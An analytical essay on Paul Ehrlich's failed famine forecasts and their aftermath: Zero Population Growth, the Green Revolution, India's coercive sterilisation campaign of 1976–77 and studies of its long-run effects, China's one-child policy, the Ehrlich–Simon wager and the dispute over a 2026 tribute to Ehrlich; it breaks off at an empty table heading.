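Ehrlich wanted the United States to control its own population, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and to support programmes abroad that combined farming with birth control. He also backed the Paddocks' triage. A Retro Report documentary lists some of his domestic proposals: a tax on children, a luxury tax on nappies and cots, prizes for childless marriages, and a blacklist of people and companies that obstructed population control.

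Ehrlich later complained that critics had misread *The Population Bomb*. *Malthus at the Movies* (Olszynko-Gryn and Ellis, 2018) describes three fictional scenarios in the book, which combined famine, plague and nuclear war. Ehrlich came to regard them as his biggest tactical error, since critics treated their failure to happen as a failed prediction. His complaint is fair about the scenarios, but the statements about famine in the prologue and first chapter, which came before them, were not fiction.

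### Zero Population Growth and its backers

In 1968 Ehrlich helped found Zero Population Growth (ZPG), which campaigned to stabilise the population of the United States and then of the world. It urged Americans to stop at two children.

Sources disagree about ZPG's size. Olszynko-Gryn and Ellis, relying on Hoff's history of American population policy, give 35,000 members in more than 400 chapters by 1971. Ehrlich told Retro Report that about 20 appearances on *The Tonight Show* had taken ZPG from six chapters and 600 members to 600 chapters and 60,000 members, and Deseret News repeats the larger numbers. The 35,000 figure is more reliable because it comes from a historian and has a date, while Ehrlich was recalling events from decades earlier and named no year. His numbers also give exactly 100 members per chapter both before and after the growth, which suggests a rough estimate. ZPG might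 have grown beyond 35,000 after 1971, but Hoff describes the movement as losing force soon afterwards.

Students were its most visible supporters. Time's *Here's When Americans Really Started to Panic About Overpopulation* (2016) describes more than 100 university chapters, hunger strikes, and fierce debates about vasectomies. Most of the young campaigners pledged to have no more than two children, but others went further. Ellen Peck, a leading advocate of having no children, wrote in ZPG's newsletter about the number of babies on daytime television. Stewart Brand, a former student of Ehrlich's who organized a public fast by 60 people in 1969, recalled that not having children became the norm, and that nobody minded if friends who had them felt uncomfortable. A pledge like this is easy to make at twenty, but it can be the largest stake anyone puts on a forecast if they keep it until it is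 too late to change their mind.

Members also tended to learn about the danger from the same few people. Zero Population Growth's leaflet recommended *Famine 1975!* and *The Population Bomb*, whose author, Ehrlich, was the organisation's first president. If he was wrong about food, thousands of members were likely to be wrong with him, which is why correlated error is so harmful.

Most of the money in the wider population movement came from institutions older and much richer than ZPG. John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council in 1952 to promote research and family planning programmes in poor countries. In 1967 it released a ten-minute Disney cartoon in which Donald Duck promoted family planning. The film cost $300,000 and came out in more than twenty languages. The Ford Foundation paid for contraceptive research and for programmes in India. The American government began funding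 family planning abroad in the mid-1960s, partly because officials feared that overcrowded, poor countries would turn communist. Its aid agency, USAID, had about $35 million for population work in 1968 and more than $100 million in 1972.

These funders had less at stake than ZPG's members. USAID had many other programmes, and the Ford and Rockefeller foundations were also paying for research into better wheat and rice. The foundations had in effect hedged against the famine forecast, and their crop research helped to prove it wrong.

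In 1969 President Richard Nixon told Congress that population growth was one of the most serious challenges facing humanity in the rest of the century. Resources' *about growth* observed that ZPG met no serious opposition in 1970, because nearly everyone accepted that growth would have to end. That view was sound, but it was a much weaker claim than the forecast of famine in the 1970s, and the broad agreement on it may have made the famine forecast look better supported than it was.

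### Why the famines did not come

For a few years, events seemed to confirm the forecast. Time reported famine in Ethiopia and across the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and warned that one poor harvest could cause massive hunger in India. Time's *What to Do* added that death rates had begun to rise in ten African nations and in some rural areas of India.

Ehrlich had expected at least 100 million people to starve in the 1970s alone, but by rough estimates, famine killed about 3 million people that decade and between 1 and 2 million in the 1980s. The worst famine of the period had already happened when he wrote. It killed tens of millions of people in China between 1959 and 1961, largely because of government policy.

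The forecast looks less wrong if the count includes deaths from malnutrition outside famines. Retro Report puts child deaths from malnutrition at about 3 million a year even in recent years. But Ehrlich's first edition had cited an estimate of 3.5 million deaths from starvation in 1968, so a similar toll in later years would not have been a new catastrophe. Ehrlich also predicted that the world's death rate would rise, which is a clearer test because it doesn't depend on what counts as starvation. The rate fell by about a quarter between 1970 and 1990.

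Part of the explanation is that people had fewer children. Women in developing regions had about six each in the late 1960s and about four by the mid-1980s. In 1971 Ehrlich had seen "no sign" of such a change in most poor countries. Brand, who once fully believed the forecast, now attributes the fall to urban growth and declining poverty, since parents no longer needed to have many children to be sure some would survive. World population growth has dropped from 2.1% a year to about 0.9%.

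Smaller families explain why the world's population fell behind von Foerster's curve in the 1990s, but they explain very little about why the famine predicted for the 1970s didn't happen. The world had 3.7 billion people in 1970. With constant growth of 2.1% a year, it would have had 4.6 billion in 1980. It actually had 4.4 billion, about 3% fewer before rounding, and by 1990 the gap was about 5%. Having 3 to 5% fewer people to feed would hardly have prevented a famine large enough to kill hundreds of millions.

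The forecasts therefore failed mainly because they were wrong about food. Plant breeders had developed short, high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, and farmers who grew them with fertiliser and irrigation harvested far more from the same land. This change became known as the Green Revolution. India's wheat crop rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Deseret News reports that the undernourished share of the world's people has fallen from 30–35% in 1970 to about 10%, and links recent threats of famine to wars that keep food from reaching people.

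The Paddocks and Ehrlich knew about the new seeds. The Paddocks judged that the seeds would not be enough to save India. Ehrlich called them a hopeful sign but wrote that nobody could yet evaluate their true potential. His caution was reasonable in 1968, but it should also have made him less sure of the famines, because whether the food ran out depended on how much the seeds would yield.

This was a failed forecast rather than an averted disaster, because Ehrlich and the Paddocks underestimated how much food the world could grow. The breeders did prevent some hunger, as they intended, but the forecasters can't count that in their favour because they had predicted that prevention would fail. Ehrlich had forecast starvation in spite of any crash programme, and the Paddocks had considered the breeders' work and found it inadequate.

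Defenders of the population movement have a stronger case on fertility. They argue that fertility would have fallen later and by less without the contraceptives and advice that governments and foundations supplied. The demographer John Bongaarts, who worked at the Population Council, attributed about two-fifths of the fall in fertility in developing countries between the early 1960s and the late 1980s to family planning programmes. In 1994 the economist Lant Pritchett answered that family size mostly follows the number of children parents want, and that programmes account for little of the difference between countries. A 2016 review by Grant Miller and Kimberly Babiarz found that, in studies of particular programmes that reported a significant effect, the programmes explained between 4 and 20% of the decline.

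The lower range is probably closer to the truth. Comparisons between countries tend to overstate the effect of programmes, because governments are more likely to run a strong one where couples already want smaller families. Using the higher estimate, Bongaarts and his co-authors calculated in 1990 that without the programmes developing countries would have had about 412 million more people by then, equal to nearly 8% of the world's population. (This is more than the 5% gap above because death rates were also falling, which would have pushed growth past 2.1% if births had not fallen too.) The programmes helped many women to have the number of children they wanted, and the effect on population has kept growing since. But that effect had only begun to build up by the 1970s, so it can't explain why the famines of that decade stayed so far below the forecast. Some programmes also did not leave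 the choice to the couple. India's sterilisation campaign of 1975 to 1977 was officially a family planning programme too.

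## Compulsory sterilisation in India and its later costs

The people most harmed by the overpopulation forecast had no part in making it. Between April 1976 and March 1977 the Indian government sterilised about 8.3 million people, many of them under threat. This happened during the Emergency, the 21 months in which Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled by decree, jailed opponents without trial and censored the press.

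### From payments to threats

India started the first national programme to slow population growth in the early 1950s. Clinics and village visits attracted few takers, so in 1966 the central government began to offer payments. Prakash's *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate* gives the rates as 30 rupees for each vasectomy and 40 for each sterilisation of a woman, which the states could divide among patients, staff and recruiters. In the state of Bihar, the number of people who accepted sterilisation or a contraceptive coil doubled within a year to 200,000. Bihar was suffering a famine after the bad harvests that Ehrlich took for the start of a world crisis, and poor people went to the sterilisation camps because they needed the money.

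Some ministers already wanted to go further. Asoka Mehta, the planning minister, called population growth "the enemy at the gate" and accepted that in such a war "some will get hurt". Sripati Chandrasekhar, a demographer who became health minister in 1967, wanted to sterilise every man with more than three children, but the cabinet refused. Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and offered helicopters and surgical instruments.

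During the Emergency, few people could refuse sterilisation. Indira Gandhi's younger son Sanjay, who held no office, made family planning the centre of his own five-point programme and toured the districts demanding results. In April 1976 the health ministry told the states that they could pass laws making sterilisation compulsory, but officials mostly forced people to undergo it without such laws.

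The central government set each state a quota and tied aid to performance. States passed the quotas down to their employees, including teachers, tax collectors and police officers in some places. Many employees had to bring in a set number of people for sterilisation every week. States could withhold pay or promotion from employees who fell short, or dismiss them. Employees with several children had to be sterilised themselves or lose benefits. One worker later recalled agreeing because "I had to save my job".

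According to Singh and Vincent's *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (2026), the government demanded a sterilisation certificate from people outside government service who wanted housing, irrigation, ration cards or public health care. In some places the police used weapons and tear gas. An elderly woman in Aligarh told the news agency PTI that men hid in fields and wells when officials came (The Week, *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past*, 2025).

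Surgeons performed 6.2 million vasectomies that year, up from about 1.5 million the year before. Officials preferred vasectomies because they took about fifteen minutes under local anaesthetic, and because men held most of the jobs that the state could threaten. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) shows that the pressure varied greatly between states. Its figures come from the Shah Commission, the official inquiry after the Emergency, and add up to slightly less than the total usually cited.

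| State or territory | Sterilised 1975–76 | Quota 1976–77 | Sterilised 1976–77 | Multiple of quota | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| Maharashtra | 611,000 | 562,000 | 833,000 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
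| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. It also received about 110,000 reports of people whom the programme's rules should have excluded, such as those over 55 or with fewer than two children. The quotas encouraged the sterilisation of ineligible people because they counted operations rather than births prevented, so a man of sixty counted the same as a man of twenty-five for a schoolteacher desperate to meet a quota.

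### Foreign money and Indian politics

American foundations had helped build the programme. In 1955 Douglas Ensminger, who ran the Ford Foundation's Delhi office, persuaded a reluctant health minister to accept two American advisers, whose expenses John D. Rockefeller III paid privately. The advisers helped write the minister's first policy statement on population. Ten years later a Population Council staff member reported hearing Indians say that their government "does whatever the Ford Foundation says" about family planning. In a 1970 report to the Indian government, the Ford Foundation raised the idea of compulsory sterilisation. It conceded that such measures might seem harsh but suggested that the urgency of the problem might warrant them.

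The American government had more influence over India, which needed its grain. President Lyndon Johnson discussed population with Gandhi during talks on food aid in 1966, and reported that India accepted the connection between the two. Prakash concludes that the Americans used aid as leverage, though no record of the conversations exists.

Foreign money mattered less during the campaign. The World Bank provided $66 million between 1972 and 1980, and Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, calculate from official records that direct foreign aid covered about a tenth of the family planning budget during the Emergency. They also repeat a claim that India received $9.39 billion in aid in 1975–76, largely to pay for family planning. The two figures are inconsistent. If even half of that sum had gone to family planning and covered a tenth of the budget, the budget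 would have been about $47 billion, or nearly half of India's annual economic output.

The campaign also had foreign approval. Organiser's *Ford, Rockefeller Foundation cajoled PM Indira Gandhi to commit human rights abuses* (2024), an article in a Hindu nationalist weekly hostile to Gandhi's party, quotes Robert McNamara of the World Bank: "At long last, India is moving to effectively address its population problem." McNamara had rejected the Paddocks' plan to let some countries starve, so even a moderate in the population movement apparently welcomed the campaign.

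Indian leaders also had their own reasons for wanting population control. In 1940, long before the Ford Foundation arrived, a planning committee of the Congress party warned that the "inferior social strata" would come to outnumber the upper castes. India put a national population programme in its first five-year plan, years before Ford's first large grant for family planning in 1959, although The India Forum's *Planning the Family, Planning the Nation* describes such a programme as a condition of Ford's help. By the late 1960s several states were denying, or proposing to deny, maternity leave to employees with three or more children. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (Williams 2014) draws on the Shah Commission's archive and argues that the government saw sterilisation as a technical cure for poverty.

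If Williams is right, officials were acting more on the economists' claim that population growth kept India poor than on Ehrlich's forecast of famine. Foreign advisers had recommended targets and payments for a decade without getting close to eight million sterilisations in a year, and it was the Indian government that decided to use force. The population movement is partly to blame because it had supplied the economic argument and much of the method, and had taught officials to treat population growth as an emergency.

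A forecast of mass death can make almost any measure seem justified. Someone certain that famine would kill ten million people a year, as Ehrlich predicted, could reason that a campaign with a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing one year of famine would save 2,000 lives on average, more than the 1,774 deaths reported to the commission. This reasoning leaves out the chance that the forecast is wrong, gives no weight to injuries short of death, and assumes that force works better than offering contraceptives to people who want them. India's experience casts doubt on the last assumption as well.

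### Defeat and retreat

In January 1977 Gandhi called an election and halted the campaign. Her Congress party lost in March. Malkin reported in Time, in *The Issue that Inflamed India*, that sterilisation had lost her more support than any other issue. Pelras and Renk found that Congress lost the largest share of seats in the states that had gone furthest beyond their sterilisation quotas. Those states also produced more complaints of wrongful arrest and other abuses, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the anger was about sterilisation and how much was about the Emergency in general.

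The new government rejected compulsion the following month. Sterilisations fell from 8.3 million to fewer than one million in 1977–78, and fewer couples took up other contraception. Karan Singh, who had been health minister during the campaign, said that family planning had become a dirty word. In the World Bank staff paper *India's Population Policy*, Gulhati (1977) judged that it would be some time before India could mount new initiatives. When the programme recovered, it relied mainly on sterilising women, which is a much more serious operation than sterilising men.

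The campaign also seems to have done little to reduce births. Singh and Vincent used a 1986–87 survey of about 54,000 households and found no evidence that births fell more in districts where sterilisation had increased most. Couples there who already had two or more children went on to have slightly more than similar couples elsewhere. But this result depends on how they measured coercion. When they used the share of couples sterilised in 1976–77 instead of the increase over the previous year, the larger families had fewer children afterwards.

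The most likely explanation is that the effect was too small for such surveys to detect. India had more than 200 million births in the decade after the campaign. If each of the 8.3 million operations had prevented one birth, births would have fallen by about 4%, but many of the sterilised men would have had no more children anyway. Frightened couples who avoided family planning altogether would then have offset some of that small reduction.

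### Vaccination and trust in medicine

In 1978 the ministry that had run the sterilisation campaign introduced a national immunisation programme, and many of the same health workers had to persuade parents to accept it. Pelras and Renk tested whether parents had become more reluctant to vaccinate their children. They used a 1982 survey of rural families to compare children born after April 1976 with their older siblings and with older children in the same village. They then checked whether the gap was wider in states that had exceeded their sterilisation quotas by more.

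Relative to their older siblings, younger children were about 14 percentage points less likely to have received any vaccine in a state that had carried out twice its sterilisation quota than in a state that had just met it. The average vaccination rate was 75%. For the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, the estimated drop was 7 points from an average of about 20%, but the comparison between siblings was too imprecise to rule out chance.

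This is the most convincing of the three long-run studies because comparing siblings removes every lasting difference between families and regions. But it covers only 16 states. The younger children also had less time to be vaccinated, which would distort the result if parents in the harshest states tended to vaccinate later. Pelras and Renk found similar but less precise estimates when they left out the youngest children. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (2023), the published version, measures coercion by district and again finds a substantial drop in vaccination.

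They argue that parents lost trust in medicine, but the survey didn't ask about trust. They infer it from the election results and from the stronger reaction among educated families, who were more likely to have read about the abuses. They also found no sign that the harshest states had cut health services. Mothers there breastfed for as long as before, so parents had not stopped looking after their children.

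Sur (2021), in *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?*, examined whether the campaign still affected vaccination forty years later. States near Delhi, where Sanjay Gandhi had the most influence, sterilised many more people than distant ones. Sur therefore used each state capital's distance from Delhi to predict the state's exposure to the campaign, and compared the predictions with vaccination rates from a 2015–16 national health survey. Average exposure to the campaign lowered the share of children with all their vaccinations by 8.1 percentage points, from a mean of 32.1%.

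This method isolates the effect of sterilisation only if distance from Delhi affects vaccination in no other way. Sur shows that distance did not predict increases in sterilisation the year before the campaign, which supports the historical story about Sanjay Gandhi. But distance could still be related to vaccination for other reasons, because north and south India already differed in ways that influence it. Gulhati's figures for 1971 put female literacy at 2.8 times the national average in distant Kerala and at less than half the average in Rajasthan, which is much nearer to Delhi. *Understanding Vaccine Hesitancy*, a revised version of Sur's paper, also estimates that child mortality is 60% higher in the more exposed places. This adds to the doubt, because it is a large effect to attribute to one year's policy four decades earlier.

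Sur provides direct evidence on trust in *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, which reports that people in the hardest-hit states had less confidence in government doctors and more in private ones, most of whom have no medical qualifications. Together with the sibling comparison, this makes lost trust a plausible cause of the fall in vaccination soon after the Emergency. The size of any effect today is much less certain.

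### Murder and reported rape

Singh and Vincent compared changes in crime from 1972 to 2013 across 199 districts, which they split at the median increase in sterilisation. In the harder-hit half, the share of couples sterilised was at least 4.4 times that of the year before. Annual murders per million people rose by about 8 more in these districts than in the others, and reported rapes by about 7 more. These differences equal 17% and 33% of the average rates over the whole period, and they lasted for decades.

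Officials did not choose districts at random, and the harder-hit ones already had lower literacy. Singh and Vincent allowed for such differences and found no sign that murder or rape had been rising faster in those districts beforehand. But the crime records begin in 1972, which leaves only four years to spot an earlier trend.

The finding on murder is stronger than the one on rape, because police nearly always record killings. The increase in reported rape was concentrated in states with more police, so part of it may reflect better recording. The estimated increase also became smaller and less certain when larger districts were given more weight.

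It is harder to explain how a vasectomy campaign could raise the murder rate for thirty years. The average man sterilised was about 35, and most people arrested for murder or rape in later decades were too young to have been sterilised. Singh and Vincent suggest that humiliation and fear changed how men behaved at home, and that boys learned from it. Surveys found less satisfied men and, on some questions, greater acceptance of wife-beating in the harder-hit districts. But these surveys compare districts long after the campaign, and nobody observed fathers passing this behaviour on to their sons.

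The three studies also support one another less than they seem to. All of them rely on government counts of sterilisations, and all compare heavily affected places, many of them in the north, with less affected ones. If something else made northern India more violent and more suspicious of doctors after 1976, all three could be wrong for the same reason. The comparison between siblings is the least exposed to this problem, though a change that affected only the north after 1976 could bias it too.

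### China's one-child policy

In 1983 the United Nations gave its first Population Award jointly to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's birth-planning programme. China had limited most urban couples to one child since 1980, and in 1983 alone it sterilised about 20 million people. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Just One Child* (2008) that the policy owed much to Western population models. In 1978 Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, met European researchers who were using engineering mathematics to model populations, in the spirit of the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*. Song then projected that China would pass four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. But senior leaders were already promoting one-child families in 1979, before newspapers published the projections, and an earlier campaign had cut fertility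 from nearly six children per woman to under three during the 1970s. This order suggests that the models mattered more for justifying the strict limit, and for silencing officials who preferred a gentler one, than for starting the policy. The limit stayed in force until the end of 2015, long after Chinese fertility had fallen below the level needed to replace the population.

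## What became of population activists and family planning after 1972

In 1972 the American birth rate fell to about two children per woman, slightly below the 2.1 that would keep the population level in the long run. Zero Population Growth (ZPG) had asked Americans to make this change, and they made it before anyone could know whether the famines predicted for the 1970s would happen. The population kept growing because the large generation born after the Second World War was reaching childbearing age and immigration continued. But ZPG could hardly use fear to persuade couples to stop at two children when the average couple already did, and it lost members during the rest of the decade.

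### Where the activists went

John Tanton, a Michigan eye doctor who was ZPG's president from 1975 to 1977, wanted the group to turn to immigration. If Americans went on having about two children each, population growth would depend largely on immigration. ZPG declined to make this its main campaign, so in 1979 Tanton founded the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which became a leading lobby for lower immigration. In 1988 newspapers published a memo in which he had asked whether the American majority would peacefully hand over power to a group that had more children. Tanton's new cause kept ZPG's aim of a stable American population, but the case for it didn't depend on a famine in India, so the failure of Ehrlich's forecast did it little harm.

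ZPG changed its name to Population Connection in 2002. It now publishes a quarterly magazine, runs an education programme and helps supporters contact Congress. The June 2026 issue of the magazine had Ehrlich on the cover and a feature in favour of gradual population decline, a more ambitious goal than the zero growth in the old name.

Some ordinary members still believe the original warning. In Population Connection's *Letters to the Editor, September 2026* (2026), a former activist from ZPG's chapter in Monterey Bay, California, recalls having dinner with Ehrlich in 1996. The world has gained 2.5 billion people since then, and the writer is convinced that "technofixes" have only delayed the disaster. Another reader remembers a lecture Ehrlich gave almost fifty years ago. In Britain, Irvine writes in *Obituary for Paul Ehrlich* (2026) that he treasures a friendly message from Ehrlich. But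 people who lost interest don't write to the magazine, and no known study has traced ZPG's members, so nobody can say whether the letter writers are typical or among the few who still care.

There is just as little evidence about the members who pledged to limit their families. WUTC (2014) reported that Ehrlich, who had one daughter, got a vasectomy to set an example. In Census Bureau surveys, about one in six American women who had been of student age in 1970 had no children by their early forties, compared with one in ten women who were in their early forties in 1976. Later marriage, better contraception and new careers could account for the whole increase, and the surveys included no questions about Ehrlich. A student who was twenty in 1970 was only thirty when the decade of predicted famines ended, so she could still decide to have children, though a man who had had a vasectomy had less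 chance of doing so.

Stewart Brand, who organised the public fast of 1969, publicly changed his mind about the forecast of famine. He told Retro Report that if the predicted end of the world keeps not happening, people should at some point conclude that the reasoning was wrong. He also came to argue for dense cities, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Dropping the forecast put little of his reputation at risk, because he was best known for the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and books that readers could use without believing a famine was coming.

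Steven Sinding spent his career on the population problem, and wrote that nothing he had seen in 45 years had changed the view that drew him to it. As a student in the 1960s he was "deeply influenced by the rise of population alarmism", he recalls in *Reflections on the changing nature of the population movement* (Sinding, 2016). He joined USAID in 1971 and rose to run its population programme worldwide. After leaving in 1991, he spent a year as the World Bank's population adviser and then directed population research at the Rockefeller Foundation. From 2002 to 2006 he headed the International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF), which has about 150 national associations.

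On that view, many human problems would be easier to solve if population grew more slowly. It involves no specific disaster or date, so a decade without famine can't refute it, and Sinding doesn't mention famine in his memoir. His daily work was also useful whether or not Ehrlich was right, since millions of women wanted contraceptives for their own reasons. A sceptic could answer that someone who has worked for population agencies all his life has every reason to keep believing in them. One memoir can't settle that, but Sinding did revise his opinion of how the programmes should work while he still depended on the field for his living.

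### The wager with Julian Simon

The best-known test of Ehrlich's ideas was a bet on raw materials, not food. The economist Julian Simon believed that scarcity drives people to find new supplies and substitutes, so resources become cheaper in the long run. Ehrlich had said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon proposed the raw materials bet instead, and let Ehrlich choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

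Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later the two sides would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. If the metals cost more than $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay it.

For example, $200 bought about 23 pounds of tin in 1980, at $8.72 a pound. By September 1990 the price had fallen to $3.88, so the same 23 pounds cost $89. Consumer prices had risen by nearly 60%, which made that $89 worth about $56 in 1980 money. Ehrlich owed the $144 difference from the original $200 on tin alone. All five metals had become cheaper after inflation. In October Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 with no note, as Weeks (2014) recounts in *The Bet*, a review of the historian Paul Sabin's book about the wager.

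Ehrlich conceded nothing. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is going well. In March 1991, Meadows compared this with another bet that had just ended. The climate scientist James Hansen had bet $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record by three measures, and he won within six months. The loser, Hugh Ellsaesser, said Hansen had been lucky. Ellsaesser was an optimist and Ehrlich a pessimist, but both kept their opinions after losing bets on terms they had agreed to.

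Ehrlich's defenders can reasonably argue that he was unlucky. Metal prices were near a peak in 1980 because an oil shock had raised the cost of everything that takes a lot of energy to produce. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet with the same five metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8%. The actual bet covered one of his 15 worst periods. *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats Simon as an investor who had bet against Ehrlich's metals on the market, and it also finds that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen the quantities carefully.

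However, the 99 periods overlap. The one that starts in 1971 shares nine of its ten years with the one that starts in 1972, so a single long boom gives Ehrlich many wins. The data cover only about ten separate decades, and in an earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon won five of the ten. Even if metal prices were equally likely to rise or fall in any decade, Ehrlich would win at least six decades out of ten about 38% of the time. A score of 61.6% is therefore weak evidence that metals tend to become scarcer, though it is enough to show that Simon's win proved very little.

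The long record favours Simon more than any single decade does. Econlib (2025) quotes an analysis which found that the world produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as in 1900, while prices have barely changed. *Luck or insight?*, published by the IEA, a free-market institute in London, calculates that the five metals have become 1.75% more abundant each year since 1900, measured by the hours of work needed to buy them. Rising wages would produce that result even if metal prices stayed the same relative to other goods. So the figure shows that people can afford more metal, which was Simon's larger point, but it doesn't show that he would usually have won the bet.

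Simon offered to bet again for $20,000. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider countered with a bet of $1,000 on each of 15 trends they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004. The list included warmer years, more carbon dioxide, less cropland per person and more deaths from AIDS. Simon refused, saying it was as if he had offered to bet on how well athletes would perform at the next Olympics and they wanted to bet on the condition of the track.

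This was partly fair, since farmers who get more from each field need less cropland per person. But Simon would have lost 11 of the 15 bets. *Care to Wager Again?* (Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, 2021) also concluded that the measurable trends had favoured Ehrlich and Schneider in that first decade. When they proposed these bets, the two were no longer offering to bet on mass starvation. The nearest item on their list was a fall in the amount of rice and wheat grown per person.

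The wager hurt other environmentalists more than its terms justified. Many commentators took Simon's win as proof that apocalyptic environmental warnings in general were wrong. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) says people still cite the bet to portray environmentalists as misguided doomsayers. Sabin, too, thinks the predictions of famine helped give environmentalists that reputation. Climate scientists thus lost some credibility over a bet on metals such as tin and tungsten, in the same year that one of their own forecasts came true.

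### Ehrlich's honours and the quarrel over a tribute

Ehrlich's career hardly suffered. In 1990, the year he lost the wager, he received a MacArthur Fellowship and shared the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards in fields that have no Nobel Prize. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) lists half a dozen more awards and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. CBS's *60 Minutes* interviewed him as an expert on extinction as late as December 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's strongly disapproving article *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*.

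One reason is that he had done important work on other subjects. In 1964 he and Peter Raven had introduced the idea of co-evolution, in which species such as caterpillars and the plants they eat shape each other's evolution. The Crafoord Prize was for research on fragmented populations of animals. But this doesn't explain all his honours, because the MacArthur Foundation also praises him as "a pioneer in alerting the public to the problems of overpopulation". His admirers evidently valued the general warning even though the famine dates were wrong. As a tenured professor with a famous paper on butterflies, he also had a much safer career than most people who join a movement staked on one prediction. The same failed forecast might well have ended the career of a campaigner with no other achievements.

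Late in life Ehrlich said only that he would now give some things in *The Population Bomb* "different emphasis". In the Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science*, he added that a scientist who still believes exactly what he said fifty years ago must work in a dull field. That is sensible as a general remark about science, but it doesn't address whether the famines he predicted came.

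Paul Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. On 18 November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a tribute that called him a visionary, which drew criticism within two weeks. Bolt (2026) attacked the tribute in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, published on the conservative site Townhall. Rotter (2026) complained in *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*, published on a blog hostile to mainstream climate science, that Ehrlich had never simply admitted he was wrong and been glad of it.

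The most detailed criticism came from outside the right. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, a column in the magazine The Argument, Demsas (2026) objects that the PNAS tribute gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph and put quotation marks around the words "failed predictions". The tribute also left out Ehrlich's wish for the United States to help India sterilise men by force. Demsas credits Ehrlich with making predictions specific enough to check. The column's title exaggerates, since he was right about co-evolution and the arithmetic of growth, but the complaint about PNAS is fair. A scientific journal that brings up a man's predictions should tell readers whether they came true, even in a eulogy. At least one other obituary, *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), was both generous and frank, honouring his science while saying that his overemphasis on population growth influenced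 oppressive policies.

### Cairo and the money for family planning

Family planning was older than the alarm about population, and many of its workers had been wary of the alliance from the start. Campaigners such as Margaret Sanger in the United States and Marie Stopes in Britain wanted women to control their own childbearing. In the 1950s many people in IPPF opposed taking money from the population movement because they feared that poor countries would associate birth control with colonialism. Then foundations and governments began spending so much that, in Sinding's account, cooperation became irresistible.

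Both sides wanted contraceptives to be available, but they disagreed about couples who didn't want them. Family planners thought couples should decide for themselves. Some officials thought population growth was too urgent to leave to couples, and they used payments, quotas and, in India and China, force. By the early 1990s a strong women's health movement had formed in opposition to such programmes. The case for urgency had also weakened, because birth rates had fallen a long way and the share of women of childbearing age in developing regions who used contraception had risen from under 10% in the mid-1960s to nearly 60%.

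Sinding admits that this opposition alarmed him and that he thought it an overreaction to abuses in a few countries. In 1992 he proposed a compromise at an IPPF conference in New Delhi. Surveys had found that many women wanted to delay or avoid another birth but were not using contraception, a gap demographers call unmet need. Sinding argued that if programmes met this need, birth rates would fall below the targets most governments had set. Governments could then abolish quotas and still get the slower population growth they wanted. If he was right, pressuring unwilling couples had been unnecessary even for the population movement's own goals.

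The women's health campaigners wanted more than this, and they largely got it at the International Conference on Population and Development in Cairo in September 1994, where governments agreed to put individuals' health and rights ahead of population targets. Sinding recalls that people who still cared about population growth rates felt isolated and demoralised. In 2000 the United Nations left family planning out of the Millennium Development Goals, its main aims for poor countries over the next fifteen years. Sinding calls 1994 to about 2008 dark years for family planning, and thinks the reformers unintentionally harmed women's health by setting off a retreat from contraception.

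A 2009 United Nations report seems to support him. It estimated that family planning's share of donor spending on population fell from 55% in 1995 to 5% in 2007. But that spending included HIV and AIDS funding, which grew enormously. The figures imply that total spending roughly quadrupled after inflation, so family planning's share would have dropped to about 13% even if its budget had stayed at the 1995 level.

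The data behind the share are also poor. They came from a survey of donors, which Petroni (2009) described in *The Decline in Funding for Family Planning*, a letter to a journal of the Guttmacher Institute, which researches reproductive health. Donors had to divide their spending between family planning, reproductive health, HIV and other sexual infections, and basic research. Many couldn't, partly because under the Cairo agreement they were supposed to stop running family planning as a separate programme. Britain, Sweden and Norway each reported spending nothing on family planning in 2005, although all three paid for it within broader health programmes. Some large foundations reported nothing at all. Petroni had filled in the survey for both the American government and a foundation, and knew how much guesswork it took.

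Bongaarts and Sinding, whose article Petroni was criticising, accepted that the categories were unreliable. In their reply, they assumed that half of all reproductive health money paid for family planning and still found a decline.

| Donor spending | 1995 | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
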